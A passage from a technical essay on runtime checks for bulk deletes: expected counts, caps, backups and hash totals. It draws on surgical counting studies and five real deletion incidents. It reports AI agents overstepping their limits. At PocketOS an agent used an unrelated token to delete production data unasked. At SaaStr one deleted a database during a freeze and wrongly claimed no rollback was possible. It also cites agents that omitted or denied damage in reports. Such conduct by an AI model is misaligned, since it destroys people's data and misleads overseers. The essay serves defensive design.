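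Those thresholds cover many kinds of action, and 20 mismatches would be far too many for one bulk delete. A reasonable rule is to let the agent correct its selector once and to pause the task after a second mismatch. The runtime should count mismatches across the whole task, so that the agent can't reset the count by rewording the selector or switching tools. No experiment supports a limit of two in particular, but it allows for one ordinary slip, and a second mismatch suggests that the agent doesn't understand what is wrong.

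The size of the mismatch could also affect the decision. With 1,340 matches, the agent has an obvious error to look for, and a person would learn little from reading the rows. With 13 matches, a person can read the whole list in under a minute and spot the customer, while the agent may just drop a row to reach 12. A small mismatch on a short list might go to a person immediately. If nobody is available, as with a clean-up job at night, the runtime should stop without changing the data.

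The person needs the expected count and its source, the affected count, the selectors tried and a sample of the rows. *GuardianAgentBench* forwards the complete history with all the guard's feedback. That history is useful as an attachment, but Citigroup's list of 711 warnings shows why a short summary should come first. The runtime should write that summary from its own records rather than rely on the agent's report. In Kaya and colleagues' study, agents wrote no report in 123 of the 739 trials with damage, and in at least 26 of the 616 reports they did write, they missed or denied the change.

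Approval should cover only what the person saw. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, a user's confirmation applies to one exact action on one recorded state of the data, and the agent can use it only once. For a bulk delete, that means approving a fixed list of rows. If the user approves 12 of the 13 accounts, the agent can delete those 12, but it can't use that approval to run its selector again.

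## How often a counting check is right

A person reviewing a mismatch will want to know how likely it is that the operation was wrong. This depends on how often the check stops wrong operations, how often it stops sound ones, and how common wrong operations are.

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong operations that the check stops. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound operations that it stops. If *w* is the share of all operations that are wrong, then the share of alarms that are real is:

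*w* × *d* / (*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*)

### A thousand bulk deletes

In an invented example, a company's agents carry out 1,000 bulk deletes, of which 10 are wrong. In six of these, the selector matches too many or too few rows. In the other four, it matches the right number of wrong rows, such as Tuesday's 12 test accounts instead of Monday's 12. A counting check can't detect those four, so it can detect at most 60 per cent of the wrong deletes, however accurately the database counts.

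The check also stops about 20 of the 990 sound deletes (2 per cent), perhaps because a user miscounted or a colleague had already removed some of the rows. Six of the 26 deletes it stops are wrong, so about 23 per cent of the alarms are real.

If the agent takes its expected count from its own faulty selector in three of the six detectable cases, the check catches only three of the ten errors. If there are still 20 false alarms, 3 of the 23 alarms, or 13 per cent, are real.

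But an agent with this habit will probably copy the number for correct deletes too, and a copied number matches whether or not the delete is correct. If the agent copies it half the time, the false alarms also fall by half, to about ten. Three of the 13 alarms are then real, which is again 23 per cent. The company would see fewer interruptions and the same share of real alarms, but the check would miss seven errors instead of four.

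The detection rate also depends on the kinds of errors agents make. In one example Anthropic has published from its internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code repository. If most errors are such misreadings, checking the agent's stated count will catch few of them.

In the next table, the detection rate stays at 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 2 per cent, and only the number of wrong deletes changes.

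| Wrong deletes per 1,000 | Errors stopped | Sound deletes stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 77% |

As agents improve, more of the alarms will therefore be false, even if the check works exactly as before.

### Sponges and instruments in surgery

The best measurements of how often a counting check is right come from operating theatres. Nurses count the sponges, needles and instruments before an operation and again at the end. If the numbers differ, the team recounts, searches the room and the patient, and may take an X-ray. These measurements apply to software only by analogy, but the studies are large and the errors are serious.

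*Managing the prevention of retained surgical instruments* (Egorova, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2008) uses hospital records of 153,263 operations from 2000 to 2004. The final count showed a discrepancy in 1,062 of them. A later review, *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013), gives the number of detected and missed items. The rest of the table follows from these figures by subtraction.

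| Final count | Item in the patient | No item in the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 17 | 1,045 |
| Correct | 5 | 152,196 |

The surgical count detected 17 of 22 items left in patients, or 77 per cent. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 92 per cent. The false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent of alarms were real, because an item was left in the patient in only about one operation in 7,000. If that happened in one operation in 100, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 53 per cent of alarms real.

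A discrepancy still raised the chance that an item had been left in the patient from one in 7,000 to about one in 62, while a correct count lowered it to about one in 30,000.

An earlier study seems to show that counts are much less reliable. For *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery*, Gawande, Studdert and colleagues (2003) searched the files of a Massachusetts malpractice insurer for claims and incident reports from 1985 to 2001. They compared two groups of patients who had undergone the same types of operation: 54 in whom surgeons had left an object and 235 in whom they had not. Staff had counted in 36 of the 54 operations. The result was known for 34, and staff had recorded 30 of those counts (88 per cent) as correct. The figure was 92 per cent among the comparison patients, so a count recorded as correct hardly distinguished the two groups.

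The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gawande and colleagues started from objects that surgeons had left behind, so their cases exclude every object that a count had helped the team find in time. Their 88 per cent therefore doesn't mean that counting misses 88 per cent of objects.

This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Egorova and colleagues report that counting prevented 54 per cent of retained items, which would be 12 of the 22. Of the other ten, five had a correct count, and half is still well below 88 per cent. Hariharan and Lobo describe an audit at the Mayo Clinic, which routinely X-rayed patients after operations on body cavities, whatever the count, and so could find objects that nobody suspected. Staff had reported a correct count for 20 of the 34 patients with a retained object, or 59 per cent, which is between the other two figures.

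If counting detected 17 items but prevented only 12 from staying in the patient, then about five real alarms didn't prevent the harm. *Risk factors and preventive strategies for unintentionally retained surgical sharps*, a systematic review, also reports that in about 20 to 50 per cent of retention events, surgeons closed the patient even though somebody knew of a discrepancy. Unlike a surgical count, which only warns the team, a runtime can roll back the delete.

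### Which lessons carry over to software

*Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles* compared a radio-frequency counter with hand counts of gauze. The hand counts were off by one piece in four of 35 rounds, while the machine was right every time. A database doesn't make such slips, which removes one cause of both missed errors and false alarms, although its count may leave out changes made by cascades and triggers.

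A randomised trial of 300 operations gives some idea of how much hand counting misses. *Bar-coding Surgical Sponges To Improve Safety* (Greenberg, Diaz-Flores and colleagues, 2008) compared ordinary counting with a system in which staff also scanned a unique code on each sponge. Staff found 32 discrepancies with the scanner and 13 without it. In one case, the scanner warned a technologist who tried to count three sponges a second time. Like a frozen list of row identifiers, the system recorded which items had been counted as well as how many.

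The manufacturer funded the trial, which was far too small to show whether scanning prevents retained sponges. Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Interventions for the Prevention of Retained Surgical Items* (2022), a systematic review, found 17 studies of ways to prevent retained items. Only the scanning trial was randomised, and the reviewers concluded that none of the interventions was especially effective.

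The 77 per cent detection rate for surgical counts doesn't apply to bulk deletes and updates. A sponge left in a patient always makes the true count one short, so a surgical count misses it only if somebody has counted wrongly, at the start or at the end. A faulty delete can match the wrong rows but the expected number of them, and no count can reveal that error. Software also counts more accurately than a nurse, so its detection rate could be higher or lower than 77 per cent.

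In both surgery and databases, a counting check can miss an error if the starting number is wrong. Gibbs and Romano (2025), in *Retained Surgical Items*, a primer for a US government health agency, describe a heart operation in which the nurses opened a second pack of sponges. Such packs should hold 10, but the manufacturer sells them by weight, and this one held 11. The nurses were busy and didn't separate the sponges to count them. At the end they counted 20, the number they expected, while the twenty-first was still next to the patient's heart. Even a perfect count at the end would have given 20. A database check can miss an error in the same way if its expected count comes from an unchecked source, such as a log that omits some of the accounts a script created.

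This surgeon examined the wound before closing only if the nurses reported a discrepancy, so their mistaken report of a correct count removed a second chance to find the sponge. A matching count on a bulk delete is likewise no reason to skip the random sample of rows or the backup.

### Why people abandon checks

False alarms can undermine a check even when its real alarms are worth the trouble. Egorova and colleagues put the extra operating-room cost of a discrepancy in heart-bypass surgery at $932. If discrepancies in other operations cost the same, then at about 62 discrepancies for each item detected, the cost is roughly $58,000 per item. Hariharan and Lobo cite an average cost of $95,000 for a retained item, mostly legal and compensation costs. On these rough figures, responding to discrepancies saves money, even before considering the harm to the patient. But in about 61 of every 62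 discrepancies, the surgeon sees only a delay, and no item is found.

Ponnaluri-Wears (2026) reports in *The count was right — until it wasn’t* how this affected staff at University of Michigan Health. Between August 2021 and June 2025, surgical teams there ordered 1,537 X-rays to look for items that might have been left in a patient, about two-thirds of them because of a discrepancy or an unreliable initial count. Only 40, or 2.6 per cent, revealed an item that the surgeon didn't already know about. Many surgeons said they were 99 per cent sure that a missing item wasn't in the patient, and some felt justified in continuing when nurses advised them to pause. Surgeons followed the rules less as they lost confidence in the count.

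Operations with a missing item took 49 minutes longer on average than all the hospital's other operations. The missing item probably explains only part of that difference, because long, complicated operations produce more miscounts.

Factories have the same difficulty. In *Mistake-Proofing Mistakes* (2020), Hamilton responds to a complaint from a viewer of his webinar that people don't want to keep using poka-yoke devices. In general, he says, people drop a tool if they see no purpose in it. One of his seven reasons is that managers add a checking step without allowing time for it, so workers must choose between speed and quality. Another is that a device traps defects but nobody investigates them, which makes workers cynical. Workers are also the first to notice when a device doesn't work, and they have little commitment to one they didn't help design.

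Hamilton's list is based on experience rather than measurement, but a German survey is consistent with it. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, mostly workplace-safety specialists, estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27 per cent of machines. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, recruited them partly through trade fairs and social media, so the figure is only a rough guide. People usually bypass a safeguard when it slows or blocks a task, most often while clearing a fault. Forty-five per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, which workers have to open and close, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

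People who run an agent get impatient and can switch off the check, widen its tolerance or approve every mismatch without reading it, as the Citigroup trader did with his warnings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, though a high rate is to be expected because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

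### Tolerances and where to require a count

In the invented example, the strict check stops six wrong deletes and 20 correct ones. If people get used to false alarms and approve half of the stopped deletes without checking them, it prevents only three losses. A looser check that stops five wrong deletes and five correct ones would prevent five losses if people checked every stopped delete.

A developer should remove the causes of false alarms before relying on a wide tolerance, for instance by taking a fresh count just before the delete and accepting a small shortfall. When a false alarm occurs, somebody should find out why and correct the cause, as Hamilton recommends for trapped defects. The tolerance should cover only the random variation that remains.

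A stated count makes most sense for destructive operations where the number comes from outside the agent. If a company required one for every update, including those that are easy to undo, agents would often have no independent number, so they would copy one from their own selector. People would also have more false alarms to review. A cap is better for such operations. The one-row check in an object-relational mapper can stay on everywhere, because users don't have to do anything and the right number is always one.

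A company can measure its own false-alarm rate before enforcing a check. For a few weeks, the runtime records each mismatch but lets the operation continue under the existing safeguards. A person then decides which of those operations were wrong.

The detection rate is harder to measure, because an error that passes the check raises no alarm. To estimate the rate, the company can run deletes with known errors on a copy of the database. Ten test deletes would be too few, since catching six of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. With 200, the uncertainty shrinks to about seven percentage points either way. The result also depends on which errors the testers choose, so they should base them on the agents' actual mistakes, including those found only when a customer complained or an administrator had to restore a backup.

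## Which real incidents a count would have caught

Published accidents are a good source of such test errors, and they also show which kinds of error a count misses. The five below happened between 2022 and 2026. Agents caused three and people caused two. All five deleted production data, the live data that a business and its customers use.

Nobody has repeated these accidents with an exact count or a cap in place, or with a safe-update mode that refuses missing or unbounded selectors, so any judgment about whether these checks would have stopped them is counterfactual. The judgments also assume that the check covered the tool in question. The five cases can't give a detection rate, because published accidents, like Gawande and colleagues' malpractice files, leave out the errors that a check caught in time.

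### An old list of resources

A count would probably have prevented an accident on 26 February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, but he added it to that setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

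Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist and started to build it again. He noticed a surprisingly long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

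While the agent was deleting duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool, Grigorev copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer so the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. The agent then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler than deleting resources through the command line. That command deletes every resource listed in the state file, which now described the real platform. Grigorev thought the suggestion was logical and didn't stop the agent.

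The command deleted the platform's database and all its automated snapshots, along with the private network, server cluster, load balancers and access server. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Before Grigorev cancelled the run, Terraform had reported each resource it created. A program could have counted those duplicates and compared that independent total with the number of deletions in Terraform's plan. The numbers would very likely have differed, because the cancelled run had built only part of a second platform, while the old state file listed the whole of the first. If the run had finished, the copy would have had about as many resources as the original. The numbers could have matched, and Terraform would have destroyed the original.

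A low enough cap would also have worked. Grigorev names at least six deleted resources, which is over the limit of five deletions suggested earlier for a Terraform plan. That limit might also have blocked a correct clean-up of the duplicates, but the reviewer would then have seen a list without the production platform's resources.

A `terraform destroy` that names no particular resource resembles a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause. Safe-update modes in databases don't cover Terraform, but a runtime could similarly reject the command and require the agent to name each resource. This would have blocked the command, though the agent could then have copied every name from the old state file.

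Each of these checks would have had to stop the command, because a warning might have done little. Grigorev saw the agent say what it was about to do, but he let it continue. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

### The right number of the wrong objects

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, had a much larger accident on 5 April 2022 that did not involve an agent. The company wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products that a customer uses, along with their data and user accounts. According to Atlassian's review (2022), the team that requested the deletion supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the apps'.

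The deletion service accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and it deleted the app or site that an identifier referred to without asking for confirmation. The script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

An exact count would almost certainly have passed. The list held one site identifier in place of each app identifier, so the team would have expected 883 deletions and got 883. A safe-update mode would also have allowed the script, because it named every object individually. A cap below 883 would have blocked the run, but it would also have blocked the correct run, and whoever approved the exception would have seen the number they expected.

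The script had passed several other checks. Colleagues had reviewed which service it called and how, but not what the identifiers stood for. A test in the staging environment couldn't reveal the error, because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first production run on 30 sites then removed only the app, as intended. But the identifiers for those 30 sites came from before the misunderstanding and were correct, so the trial didn't test the list that followed. A trial batch is good evidence only if it comes from the list that the full run will use, preferably as a random sample.

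Atlassian's technology chief wrote that the script was run in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong identifiers (TechRadar, 2022). The script could either mark data for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently, and no count would reveal that the wrong mode had been chosen.

Atlassian had backups, but it had never prepared to restore hundreds of sites at once. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch of sites. A faster second method, which reused the old site identifiers, took about 12 hours a site. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April. Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data.

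A cumulative budget would have limited the damage without detecting the error. The script ran for 23 minutes, and the first customer complained eight minutes after it started. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted around 300 sites by then. Atlassian's engineers connected the complaint with the script 75 minutes after the start. With a budget of 30 sites every two hours, they would have made the connection during the first pause, with only 30 sites to restore. The whole job would have taken about two and a half days, which seems acceptable for removing an outdated app. Atlassian has since adopted a similar approach. It tries any new kind of deletion on its own sites first, then rolls it out to customers in stages.

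The same kind of error can involve a single object. On 13 April 2026, a customer of Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, found that a database wouldn't start because two volumes, or virtual disks, were competing for the same place in the file system. The customer deleted the wrong one, which contained the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A count wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the customer had meant to delete one volume and did. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't record any recovery.

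Mistaking production for staging has the same effect, because staging often has the same tables and may have similar row counts. Kaya and colleagues ran a set of scripted mistakes against databases, and none of the guards they tested stopped a staging clean-up aimed at production.

### One object that contains everything

Eleven days after that customer deleted the wrong volume, an agent deleted another volume on Railway. The volume belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it searched for an access token, found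 one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the production database.

The request named one volume by its identifier, so the affected count was 1. If the tool had required an expected count, the agent would presumably have stated 1 and passed the check. A cap would not have stopped the deletion either, because any cap that allows deletions allows at least one. The command had a precise selector, so a safe-update mode would also have accepted it.

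The delete also affected the backups, though PocketOS and Railway give different accounts. Crane wrote before the recovery that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that the company also keeps disaster backups at another location. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data from such backups in about an hour. The disruption lasted longer for the rental firms. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, and Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April, quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026). In between, he helped his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

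The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model produces such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what caused the action. If the explanation is right, PocketOS also belongs to the previous class, since the agent meant to delete one staging volume and instead deleted one production volume.

### When the right number is zero

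Nobody had asked for a deletion at PocketOS, so the correct expected count was zero. It was also zero in the best-known accident of this kind. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze on changes, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

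It is harder to judge what a check would have done here, because the sequence of events is unclear. The Stack (2025) notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or a full account of what happened. The command is known only from the agent's messages, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces. The agent wrote that it ran `npm run db:push` after the database appeared empty and a tool called Drizzle reported no changes. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code. But if the database already looked empty, an earlier command may have deleted the data.

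If the agent's account is right, the usual checks would probably have missed the loss. Like `TRUNCATE`, a command that changes a table's structure normally reports no affected rows, so there would have been no number to check against an exact count or a cap, and a safe-update mode would not have blocked it. To catch the loss, the runtime would have had to count the rows itself before and after the command, check that the count hadn't changed, and be able to undo the command if it had.

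During a freeze, giving the agent a read-only login is a simpler way to enforce a count of zero. It needs no counting, and it also blocks changes that leave the number of rows the same, such as overwriting every name in a table. The equivalent for PocketOS would have been a narrower token. Crane had created a token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious.

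After the accident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, introduced automatic separation of development and production databases. Until then, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit had used a single database for previews, testing and production. With separate databases, the same command would have damaged only a test copy.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him saying that the rollback worked. The harm was smaller than the headlines suggested because he had been testing the service with a demonstration application, though heise online reports that he lost around 100 hours of work.

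### The five accidents compared

The table sets out the counterfactual judgements. "Safe-update mode" includes equivalent rules for tools other than databases.

| Accident | What the deletion removed | Exact count | Safe-update mode | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, April 2022 | 883 customer sites | No, 883 expected | No, the script listed every site | Only as a budget with pauses, which would limit the loss |
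| SaaStr, July 2025 | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Unclear, probably not | Probably not | Unclear, probably not |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A whole platform, including its database | Probably | Yes, if it covered `terraform destroy` | Yes, at five resources |
| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 | One volume | No, 1 expected | No | No |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | One volume | No, if the agent stated 1 | No | No |

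Only the DataTalks.Club accident resembles the test accounts example, where the selector covered far more than the user had asked for. Other accidents of this type do happen, such as when an engineer removed too many of Amazon's S3 servers. But a company that relied only on counting the objects named in a command would have missed most of the accidents in the table.

### Counting what an object contains

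One improvement is to expand each identifier before counting, as with the folders and mailing lists earlier, and to report by type what the deletion would remove or affect. Atlassian's service could have answered the request like this:

| Type | Expected deletions | Deletions in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 883 | 0 |
| Sites | 0 | 883 |
| Total | 883 | 883 |

The total matches, but the numbers for each type don't. This check needs no new information from the team that requested the deletion, because they already knew they wanted to delete apps and no sites. Separate commands for apps and sites would do the same job even more simply, because the app command could refuse any site identifier.

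For a single container, such as a volume, the most useful expected number is often zero. An administrator can decide in advance that staging jobs should never delete a volume that a production service uses. The expected number of production services using the volume is then zero for every staging job, and it doesn't depend on the agent. This check would probably have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, provided that Railway's records correctly showed which services used the volume.

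Contents can also help a person to tell two objects apart. Suppose that the customer with two competing volumes had seen this preview, with invented figures:

```
volume A   0.04 GB   last write 3 March
volume B   11 GB     last write 13 April, 20:31
```

Most people would realise that volume B held the live data. The count of volumes is the same whichever one they choose, but the size and date differ.

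What a program can count depends on where it runs. A hosting company can measure the size of a volume and see which services use it, but it usually can't count the rows of a customer's database without logging in to it. The database server can count the rows, though counting a very large table exactly takes time. An estimate is normally good enough, because the program only has to distinguish an almost empty table from one with 1.9 million rows.

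The program should count backups as well. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the command that deleted the data also removed the backups or made them look unavailable to the customer. A minimum like the one for Amazon's servers could allow a delete only if at least one recent backup would survive it, somewhere the agent can't reach. Such a rule would have blocked the command at DataTalks.Club.

The study by Kaya and colleagues also suggests that backups need their own protection. Of the 392 trials with default permissions that ended in a permanent loss, 215 lost only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these came from one task, which told agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the copy. In the rest, agents were trying to free disk space and dropped the copy because it was the easiest thing to remove. A count would have shown that one or more tables were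 deleted, but not that one of them was the only copy from which anyone could restore the orders.

Grigorev now uses a row count to test backups. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query that counts the rows in one table, to confirm that the restored copy works. Comparing the count with the previous night's would make the test stronger, since the query would still succeed on a backup that had lost half its rows.

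A report of what was deleted is useful even afterwards if the deletion can still be undone. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through its API would now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. Atlassian likewise decided to put customer data through a recoverable stage before final deletion, and later reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites (Atlassian, 2022).

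A delay needs no expected count and covers all three kinds of error that a count misses, but it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. When someone deletes a volume through Railway's website, Railway sends an email with a link to restore it. The recipient is much more likely to notice a mistake if that email mentions that the volume held 11 gigabytes and served the production database than if it reads only "You deleted 1 volume".

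### Control totals and hash totals

Counting the contents doesn't help when the wrong objects look just like the right ones. If an agent deletes Tuesday's 12 test accounts instead of Monday's, the number, type and size of the records may all be the same. The program then has to check which accounts they are.

Accountants and bank clerks faced this problem long before databases. Before a department sent a batch of paper records for processing, a clerk calculated some totals, and the people who processed the batch calculated them again at the end. These totals were the number of records and two kinds of sum. A control total adds up a meaningful quantity, such as the dollars in a batch of payments. A hash total adds up numbers whose sum is otherwise meaningless, such as account numbers, because if the sum changes, at least one of those numbers has changed.

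American banks still use both in the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carries payments such as salaries and household bills. A company sends its payments in batches, and each batch ends with a control record containing the number of entries, the total debits, the total credits and a hash total called the entry hash. To calculate the entry hash, the sender treats the first eight digits of the recipient bank's routing number in each entry as a single number, then adds these numbers together. If the sum has more than ten digits, the sender keeps only the last ten. The network's operator repeats the calculation and rejects the batch if the result is different.

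Suppose that a company sends three payments of $500, and that an error changes the third recipient's bank. The bank numbers are invented.

| | Intended batch | Batch with an error |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 02100010 | 02100010 |
| Second bank | 05300020 | 05300020 |
| Third bank | 12100030 | 11100040 |
| Number of payments | 3 | 3 |
| Total amount | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Entry hash | 0019500060 | 0018500070 |

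The number of payments and the total amount are the same in both batches, so only the entry hash reveals the error. The hash covers banks, not individual accounts, so all three totals would have matched if the error had sent the money to a different customer of the same bank.

The same method works for a bulk delete. Suppose that the script that created Monday's test accounts gave them the numbers 51,001 to 51,012, and wrote in its log that it had created 12 accounts whose numbers add up to 612,078. In PostgreSQL, a program can delete the selected accounts and calculate both totals in one statement:

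```sql
BEGIN;
WITH gone AS (
    DELETE FROM accounts
    WHERE email LIKE '%test%' AND created_on = DATE '2026-10-05'
    RETURNING id
)
SELECT count(*), sum(id) FROM gone;
```

The program then commits only if the result is 12 and 612,078. The table shows what happens with three different selections.

| Accounts selected | Count | Sum of account numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,001 to 51,012 (Monday's) | 12 | 612,078 | Commit |
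| 51,040 to 51,051 (Tuesday's) | 12 | 612,546 | Rollback |
| 51,000, 51,002 to 51,011, and 51,013 | 12 | 612,078 | Commit |

In the last row, the selector missed two of Monday's accounts and included two others. One of the wrong numbers is one too low and the other is one too high, so the errors cancel. This is unlikely by chance when account numbers are scattered, but neighbouring numbers make it more likely.

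A cryptographic hash, like the one described earlier for files, avoids this weakness. The program sorts the account numbers and hashes the whole list, rather than adding the numbers up as a hash total does, and for practical purposes any change to the list gives a different result. Comparing two complete lists is still better, so hash totals are most useful when the source keeps or sends only a summary, like the script's log in this example.

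A control total can help even when nobody has supplied a number for the job. Test accounts shouldn't have paid for anything, so the administrator can set the expected total of the deleted accounts' payments to $0 in advance, as with the production services. If one of the 12 accounts belongs to a customer who once spent $40, the total is $40 and the program rolls back the deletion. The check would miss a customer who had never bought anything, and it wouldn't distinguish Monday's test accounts from Tuesday's.

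Like an expected count, all of these totals need a source independent of the selector. If Atlassian's requesting team had added up the identifiers on its list, and the script had added them up again, the sums would have matched, because both would have come from the same list of sites. A hash total detects a list that changes between steps. To detect a list that was wrong from the start, Atlassian would have had to calculate the total separately, from its own records of where the outdated app was installed.
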